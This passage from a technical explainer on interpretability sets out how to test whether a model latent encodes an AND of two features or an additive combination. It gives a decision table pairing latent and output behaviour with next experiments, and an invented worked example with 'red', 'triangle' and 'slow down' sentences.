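Before reaching a verdict, the experimenter should check that neither the size of the edits nor the output scale produced the interaction. In the table below, a response counts as an AND if I is clearly positive and each constituent alone has a negligible effect. It counts as additive if I passes the equivalence test within each kind of prompt. A response that meets neither set of criteria needs more data or a different description, such as a partial sum or an OR.

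| Latent | Model's output | What the experimenter can conclude | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | The latent and the behavior both follow the conjunction, but the behavior may not depend on the latent | Swap the part of the composite that lies outside the "red" and "triangle" directions, and see whether the output follows it |
| AND | Additive | This behavior does not depend on the conjunction; the latent may be an encoder artifact or represent something the behavior does not use | Measure the latent's pre-activation and the interaction vector, then try an output that should require both constituents |
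| Additive | AND | The model combines the constituents, but this latent does not represent the conjunction | Look for an interaction vector in other directions and in later layers, and remove it |
| Additive | Additive | There is no evidence of a conjunction at these doses and for this output; the latent probably merges two features | Test stronger doses and another output, then relabel the latent as a sum if the result holds |

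In the invented example, suppose the latent is an AND in both kinds of sentence. The plain sentences belong in the first row, and the next step is to swap the composite while keeping red and triangle fixed. The sentences with "slow down" do not fit any row, because the output behaves like an OR. In those sentences, red alone raises the logit difference by 1.7 while the latent stays almost off, so most of the rise must come through a path that bypasses the latent.
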